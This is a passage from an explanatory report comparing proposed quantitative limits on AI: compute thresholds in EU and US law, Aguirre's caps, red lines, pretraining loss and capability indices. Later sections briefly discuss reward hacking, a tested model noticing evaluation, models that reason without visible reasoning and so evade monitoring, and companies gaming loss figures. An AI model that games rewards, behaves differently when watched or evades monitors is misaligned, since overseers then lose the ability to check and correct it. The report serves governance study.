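Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge limits to the comparison with the environment. The evidence comes mainly from social science, and researchers have not settled how computing power relates to social harm. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whatever produced it, but the effect of a given amount of computing depends on what people use it for and how society responds. Computing can also do a lot of good. They do not know at what level the total harm outweighs the benefits, but they say the level probably differs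 between personal and public uses, so it might make sense to limit computing for entertainment while expanding it in hospitals.

For Thomä, the crucial difference is that Silicon Boundaries can move. Stronger regulation, better digital literacy, robust institutions and attractive alternatives to screens push them outwards, so a society can safely absorb more AI. Weak institutions, or products designed to exploit people's vulnerabilities, bring them closer. The boundaries may also affect one another, as planetary boundaries do.

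He contrasts this with the climate, where he says that "the physics does not negotiate" and cites 1.5°C and 2°C as relatively clear physical thresholds. This overstates how firm the climate limits are, but he is right that the two cases differ. Better schools may help a country withstand more disinformation, but they don't change the temperature at which an ice sheet melts. A government could therefore stay within a Silicon Boundary by strengthening society, without restricting AI at all. A company that wanted to sell more AI could also claim that society had already become strong enough, and without a measurement it would be hard to prove the company wrong.

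The report roughly estimates the damage from crossing the boundaries, but not how much AI use would cross them. Unemployment might rise by 5–10% in a pessimistic scenario, and political instability might reduce global growth by 10%. The report also compares the health effects of loneliness to those of smoking 15 cigarettes a day, but it does not estimate how many people AI makes lonely.

### Why the project is aimed at investors

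The project's main audience is investors, and its model is the "carbon bubble". Campaigners argued in the early 2010s that fossil fuel companies owned far more coal, oil and gas than the world could burn while keeping warming to 2°C, so some of those reserves might become worthless. Thomä and Caldecott think a "Silicon Bubble" could form in the same way if companies build more computing capacity than society will tolerate. They cite a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion in spending on data centres between 2025 and 2028. The carbon campaigners had a budget of 565 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2011 to 2050. Thomä and Caldecott do not yet have an equivalent budget for computing, so nobody can calculate how much of the $2.9 trillion is at risk.

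They offer four scenarios, on a grid adapted from one that central banks use for climate risk. The axes are the risk to society and the risk that investments in AI lose value. In "Goldilocks", both risks stay low because the benefits of AI outweigh its harms. In "Luddite", regulation, a consumer backlash and poor economics hold AI back, which protects society but causes heavy losses in the technology sector. In the other two, AI spreads without restraint. In "Gilded Cage", the harm is serious and the economy is divided, but technology companies still do well. In "Icarus", the harm is so disruptive that these companies lose money too.

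The project plans to give investors indicators and tools for judging whether a company widens or narrows the safe operating space. Investors could then press companies to change course or put their money elsewhere, a kind of enforcement without sanctions. This would work better in some scenarios than in others. An investor who expects Icarus has a strong financial reason to ask for restraint, but one who expects Gilded Cage can make a good return while society crosses its boundaries, and would need some other reason to object.

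The researchers also work with policymakers, and they plan to include public policy recommendations in the results of their three-year programme. So far, Silicon Boundaries is a list of things worth measuring, with a plausible but partial idea of who might act on the measurements.

### A welfare floor with a formula

*The Human Utility Factor*, a July 2026 paper by the independent researcher Sivasathivel Kandasamy, gives numbers, which Silicon Boundaries does not. Its control variable is how many hours of a 40-hour working week automation takes over. Kandasamy uses this to calculate a welfare score with three components: agency, which depends on employment and adequate pay; wellbeing, which depends on time for family and rest; and economic stability, which is income per person adjusted for inequality. Kandasamy multiplies the components, so a collapse in one pulls the whole score towards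 zero, and sets the floor for the score at 1.0.

The effect of automation on the score depends largely on who gets the hours it saves. In an economy modelled on Canada, where workers get back 70% of those hours, welfare peaks when automation takes over about 20 hours a week. In a model of the United States, where workers get back only 10%, welfare is highest with no automation.

Kandasamy also derives a minimum share that workers must get back before any automation can raise welfare, and puts it at 42% for the American model, but the paper's own inputs give 24%. Those inputs include a productivity gain of 6.6%, but the cited estimate is 0.66%, which would raise the minimum to about 75%. The formula also doesn't follow from the rest of the model, because it ignores the gain in wellbeing from the first hours that automation frees. The United States falls short of all three figures, but a country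 at 50% would pass or fail depending on which one its regulator used.

The floor is also flawed, because a society with 95% of its workforce employed would be below it before adopting any AI. With no automation, the model's formula gives such a society a score of 0.90.

A simulation in the paper shows a further weakness. Kandasamy had software agents play government, industry and the population, and learn by trial and error to raise the score. In the American model, the agents automated 30 to 40 hours a week and reached scores of 1.4 to 1.7, well above the floor. People had plenty of free time, but their wages had fallen below a living wage. Kandasamy concludes that regulators would have to enforce the minimum share separately, because a good overall score can hide the harm it is meant to prevent.

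To make the floor binding, Kandasamy proposes an annex to the EU's AI Act with a trigger threshold: a company would face closer oversight if its planned automation pushed the national score below a set level. Kandasamy also suggests that a pause on further automation may be justified in countries where workers get back too little. The annex would probably miss most of the problem. Kandasamy argues that the danger comes from many companies automating at once, each within the rules, and hardly any of them is large enough to move a national score alone.

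## Which thresholds for AI exist or have been proposed, and do any of them limit its scale?

The AI Act, which Kandasamy wants to amend, and laws in California and New York already set numerical thresholds for AI models. These thresholds apply to the training of a single model, and crossing one triggers legal obligations. Caps on compute exist only in proposals, and the best known of these would limit the size and speed of individual AI systems rather than how much AI a society uses.

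### The European Union: 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

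A developer whose model crosses the threshold must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It intends to try persuasion first, and describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers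 related to AI Act obligations*.

### How to estimate training compute

A short formula gives a model's approximate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

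Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

The other method, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run and the speed at which the chips actually ran. Erben and colleagues suggest that agreement between the two estimates could help regulators check a developer's figure.

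### The United States: 10²⁶ operations

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, sets the same threshold and adds a second condition, that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

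SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and applies its full requirements only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a risk framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the framework must cover how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it secures unreleased models. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.

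The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. The final version has the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and the same revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

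Large developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act.

The revenue test is the closest either state comes to measuring deployment, because a company usually earns more as more people use its models. But it is a crude measure, since a company can also earn $500 million from products unrelated to AI. The test also determines only which companies have the full duties, and does not limit how much they may sell.

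Both laws may face a federal challenge. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Who chose these numbers, and why?

European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to catch the most capable models of the time. The Act's preamble calls this an initial threshold that the Commission should adjust as technology changes. The American figure was ten times higher, above the training compute of any model known in 2023.

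No one has shown that models suddenly become more dangerous at either number. Erben and colleagues write that the question of which models to cover is difficult to answer "from a purely scientific perspective", because the answer also depends on the regulation's purpose. They recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

Apart from the link with capability, their case for measuring compute is mostly practical. Outsiders can check the figure, possibly with help from the companies that rent out the chips. Using more compute also costs more, so the duties fall on developers with plenty of money. They acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened, so it is unclear how long a limit in FLOP would remain meaningful.

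A threshold meant to catch the top 20 models ranks them, so it has to rise as the industry grows, even though a model that drops out of the top 20 is no safer than before. A planetary boundary marks a level of risk, so it doesn't need to rise as the activity it measures grows.

Some of the pressure to raise the European threshold has come from France and Germany, which wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to the MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). There is also a respectable argument for revising it, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about the dangers of AI, supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had not committed to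 changing it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, Llama 3.1 405B would, without any change to the model, no longer meet the presumption.

The European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### Aguirre's two caps

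The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed actual caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that combines high capability, autonomy and generality. The caps are meant above all to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he thinks nobody could control.

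One cap limits the total compute behind any output of an AI model to 10²⁷ FLOP. This includes both training the model and producing the output, though training usually makes up nearly all of it. The other cap limits an AI system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, can do 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the speed cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. Running continuously at that speed, they would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

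Aguirre also proposes requiring developers to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP of total compute or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Both thresholds are well below the caps.

His strict counting rules cover distillation, a common technique in which a developer uses a large model to produce training material for a smaller one. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* count the training of both models towards the smaller one's total. If a developer spent 10²⁴ FLOP on a small model and used Llama 3.1 405B as its teacher, the small model's total would be at least 3.9 × 10²⁵. Without such a rule, a company could nominally stay under the cap by training a series of small models on the output of a huge one. The huge model would still need to be legal, but the rule also makes an illegal one harder to hide.

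Aguirre sets out how governments could impose the caps:

1. The US government asks companies that operate in the country or use American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. Within about a year, it requires developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires makers of AI chips to build in controls. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
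3. The United States, China and other countries that host advanced chipmaking negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. It can lower the caps if better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raise them if developers can show that larger systems are safe.

The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. The plan describes in detail how a cap might work once states want one, but includes less about what would make them want it.

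The choice of 10²⁷ rests on little evidence, as Aguirre more or less concedes. He notes that it exceeded the compute used to train any AI system at the time, and that a larger or smaller number might be justified. He also writes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The cap is therefore much less firmly grounded than the CO2 boundary, for which scientists could start from the past behaviour of ice sheets.

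The rate cap applies to each AI system separately, so it does not limit total deployment. Aguirre defines the rate as the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. Ten unconnected systems, each running at the maximum rate, would all comply. He also expects that a compute limit would probably not prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit were quite low.

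Other proposals would go further. *A Narrow Path* would ban certain kinds of AI and move all frontier development into a single international body. Aguirre endorses that plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that also caps training.

### Red lines

A red line forbids a use or a capability, usually without a numerical threshold. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people, urges governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Aguirre would forbid AI systems that replicate and evolve by themselves, are designed to escape confinement, or can improve themselves without human help.

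Some red lines are already law. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added two practices to its list of prohibitions: AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

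In effect, a red line is a cap of zero on one kind of AI, like the boundary of zero for novel entities. Zero is easier to defend for the AI red line, because hardly anyone depends on AI-generated abuse material, while everyone depends on some synthetic chemicals. It also means lawmakers don't have to decide how much to allow.

Bans on capabilities are harder to apply than bans on uses because someone has to decide, for instance, how much human help a system may receive before its self-improvement no longer counts as autonomous. AI companies face the same difficulty with the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Even when a red line works, it does not limit the growth of whatever it permits.

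### A service with a billion users

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how much AI use the training thresholds miss. Suppose a chatbot runs on a model with 100 billion parameters. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Suppose also that a billion people each use 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,500 words.

The service would process 10¹³ tokens a day, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, it would reach the European training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in five days and the American figure of 10²⁶ in 50 days. Passing them would have no legal consequence, because the thresholds count only the compute used to make a model.

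The model might never have crossed a threshold in training either. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, just below the European threshold. The chatbot would then use as much compute every four and a half days as the whole training run, and about 80 times as much in a year.

Aguirre's rate cap would not stop this service. Even if regulators treated the entire service as one system, its 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day would average about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ per second, less than a quarter of the cap. The company could quadruple its use and still comply, and to grow further it could divide its customers between two separate systems.

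The AI Act contains one number that concerns deployment. The Commission considers a model's reach, among other criteria, when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users, but the Act sets no threshold for that number.

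In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest how the Commission could use this criterion. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and propose that developers above certain thresholds report their monthly users. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that leans slightly to one side of a political question may have little effect on any one person but could shift public opinion across millions of users. They consider these harms less severe than those that very capable models might cause, but almost certainly already happening.

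This shows that a law can take account of how widely people use a model. But designation only brings the same duties as crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer may keep adding users. The criterion also applies to each model separately, so ten models with 9,000 business users each would not meet it, despite having 90,000 in total. Röttger and colleagues leave out the disruption of labour markets by AI in general because the Act regulates specific models. A limit on total deployment would be most useful for that kind of harm.

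The table compares the main thresholds and proposals.

| Threshold | Quantity | Trigger or cap | Does it limit deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Training compute of one model | Trigger | No |
| EU AI Act: 10,000 business users | Reach of one model | Trigger, at the Commission's discretion | No, but it takes deployment into account |
| California's SB 53: 10²⁶ operations | Training compute of one model | Trigger | No |
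| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027: 10²⁶ operations | Training compute of one model | Trigger | No |
| US order of 2023, now revoked: 10²⁶ operations | Training compute of one model | Trigger | No |
| Aguirre's proposal: 10²⁷ FLOP | Total compute behind an output | Cap | No |
| Aguirre's proposal: 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Running speed of one AI system | Cap | Only within a single system |
| Red lines | Usually no number | Ban | Only for the forbidden uses or systems |

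## In what quantity could a limit on AI be measured?

Lawmakers wrote almost all of today's AI thresholds in FLOP, partly because a developer can estimate the figure in advance and a regulator can check it. A control variable for a lasting limit has to meet stricter requirements. It should rise with the danger, and outsiders should be able to measure it. A given value should indicate the same level of danger in ten years as it does now, and a company should not be able to lower its measured value without reducing the danger.

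CO2 does well on all of these. Scientists have measured it on a mountain in Hawaii since 1958, and they don't need permission from anyone who burns coal. The only ways to lower the reading are to emit less CO2 or take some out of the air. The effect of a given concentration on the Earth's energy balance is a matter of physics. Myhre, Highwood and colleagues gave a widely used approximation in *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases* (1998):

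radiative forcing ≈ 5.35 × ln(CO2 concentration in ppm ÷ 280)

A CO2 concentration of 350 ppm produces about 1.2 watts per square metre of radiative forcing. This was true in 2009 and will be true in 2050, because the formula relating concentration to forcing has no term for technology. Engineers can find ways to burn less coal, but they cannot make a tonne of CO2 warm the planet six times as much. In AI, technical advances produce a gain of roughly that size every year.

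### Training compute

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If that rate continues:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6ᵗ

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The compute required would drop below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, the capability would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, barely above that threshold.

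The amount of hardware needed to reach a given capability also shrinks. By Aguirre's estimate of chip speeds, 10,000 H100s running at full speed would need 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, 1,000 H100s could reach the same capability in 32 days. Real training runs are slower, but the ratio between the two cases would be the same.

A fixed limit therefore loosens every year. In two years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The climate boundary would loosen as fast if each ppm of CO₂ above the pre-industrial level became six times as harmful every year. To give the same protection, scientists would then have to lower the boundary from 70 ppm above the pre-industrial level to 12 ppm after one year and 2 ppm after two.

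On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a post in which Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that outsiders often overestimate the company's training compute. The laws in California and New York define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of that year's Claude models fall outside the definition, however capable they are.

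The total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the news very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. But "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the post suspects that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

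Researchers were already debating this weakness two years earlier. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for deciding what their developers must do. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, citing small new models that outperformed much larger old ones. Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's argument, but the weakness is worse for a cap than for a filter. If a filter misses a dangerous model, a regulator can still single it out by other means, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, whereas a cap in FLOP would permit the model.

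The usual remedy is to update the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for about 15 months of progress, after which lawmakers would have to lower it again. Each reduction also extends the rule to smaller developers, and eventually it would cover university laboratories.

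A threshold meant to cover only the newest models has to rise as the industry grows, while a limit on a particular capability has to fall. A law that merely promises regular updates therefore doesn't specify whether the limit will tighten or loosen.

A limit on the compute used in a model's final training run would leave out the work of finding out how to train it, which may use much of the compute behind the model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

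### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids part of the drift, because it measures what training achieved instead of how much computing it took. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For every position in a text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is an average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

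A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If a better algorithm makes predictions more accurate, the loss falls even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would cover the improvement.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022. The company's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. He wrote that publishing the figures would help competitors but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

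Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on another limit and milestone.

He expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own software, which it keeps out of the training data. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss in that range means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904 (about 40%), GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 (about 47%), and an unreleased model from November 2026 has 0.732.

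The window is a forecast, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. It comes from extrapolating recent progress and has no equivalent of the ice-age evidence behind the CO2 boundary. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

The strongest argument for using loss is that it makes up for some weaknesses of capability tests. A test can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to test for, while a sharp fall in loss may be a sign of abilities that nobody has looked for yet. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not hit a ceiling as quickly as exam-style tests do.

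### How soon would OpenAI reach the window?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

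At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's window in two and a half months and to the bottom in four, passing through it around February and March 2027. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach the top and more than two years to reach the bottom, so negotiators who trusted the old trend would think they had far more time to agree on a limit.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden drop reflects catching up, which fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss.

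But Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, which a problem specific to OpenAI cannot explain. On Anthropic's own scale, loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225 (the latter for an unreleased model), or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI. This suggests that OpenAI's figures combine a real acceleration with some catching up.

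### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Taken literally, a common limit of 0.68 would have applied to Claude 1 in 2023, even though that model was much weaker than today's. Anthropic's figure for it is 0.313. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the companies measure loss on different texts and in different units.

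Part of the difference comes from how each company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If a limit on loss per token weren't adjusted for this, Anthropic's models would look much closer to it.

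This problem is solvable. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same result. An independent body could also test every company's models on the same secret text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could create such a dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). But the text would have to stay the same for years, because changing it would change the scale, and it would have to stay out of every company's training data.

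### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models illustrate this. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

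| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss fell by only 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 while the score rose by 22 points, whereas a fall of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra came with a rise of 27. The gain in capability for a given fall in loss therefore depends on what the developer does after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had almost identical loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

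The relationship also changed in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster but growth in their capability index score did not accelerate as much. METR has since suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Loss measures one prediction at a time, so it would not measure an ability to work through a long problem. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

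Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Faking a low score on tests of the finished model is riskier, because the company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about a good one.

Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure. They want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to see whether the company has hidden any abilities. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating. Other cases may be unclear, because a company could have good reasons to train its models to do something other than predict the next token.

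His last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI more dangerous. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores in ways nobody intended. Anthropic gave four models the same later training and tested them for misaligned behaviour. The models with stronger pretraining did better, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

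Four models are weak evidence, and the largest one was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI has also found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve along with them. He may be right, but the argument depends on a forecast about monitoring, an ability that Pachocki wants to see proven before developers go further.

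### Would a limit on loss still help?

Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains from later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, conclude that a limit on loss would do more good than harm. It would slow the development of more capable models, and companies could fix loopholes as they found them. But they prefer other ways to slow AI down, one of which Larsen helped design.

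They worry most about algorithmic progress that companies make but do not use. Suppose companies stop at a given loss for a year while their researchers keep finding better methods. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall sixfold in that year. If the limit were then lifted or broken, a company could apply all the new methods at once and return to something close to the old trend. The methods could also leak to a developer that had never accepted the limit.

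That would make the limit less effective but not necessarily harmful. A one-year delay would give safety researchers an extra year, and would be counterproductive only if the later burst of progress did more damage than the extra time prevented. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would be much more supportive of a rule that also restricted the development of better methods.

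Nothing similar happens when a country stays within its carbon budget. Engineers may improve coal plants in the meantime, but the CO2 that the country did not emit does not build up and enter the air all at once later.

### Testing the finished model

To account for what loss does not capture, Kaplan would also track the model's overall capability after all its training, using a measure like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index compares models that were given different tests by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. An examiner can similarly compare two classes that sat different papers if some of the questions were the same. The comparison is more reliable when the models have more tests in common.

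Keeping scores comparable over time is difficult because models eventually approach the maximum score on each test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest honest score at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Even a much better model could hardly score higher. Epoch AI then has to add harder tests and link them to the old ones, and any mistake in linking them affects every later score.

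A limit would also need one official version of the index. The reference page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also tested its Claude models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in the public set-up, which may have favoured Claude. Private tests have the advantage that developers cannot train on questions they haven't seen, but outsiders cannot check the results.

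A capability index has another drawback as a cap, because developers can only measure a model's final capability after they have built it. A company can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but it might not discover that a model breaks a capability cap until after training it.

Kaplan also wants to track how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speed-up comes closest to what he and Pachocki fear, AI that improves itself faster than people can oversee it, but it is very hard to measure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, yet researchers from both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found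 most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

### The share of compute spent on making AI more capable

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the work that leads to stronger models, rather than the models themselves. The limit would be measured as the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research, which includes experimenting with new algorithms, training more capable models and producing data for them.

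Companies would measure and report it as follows:

1. They log every job on their chips, with the number of chip-hours, the user, the type of chip and, where relevant, the model and data.
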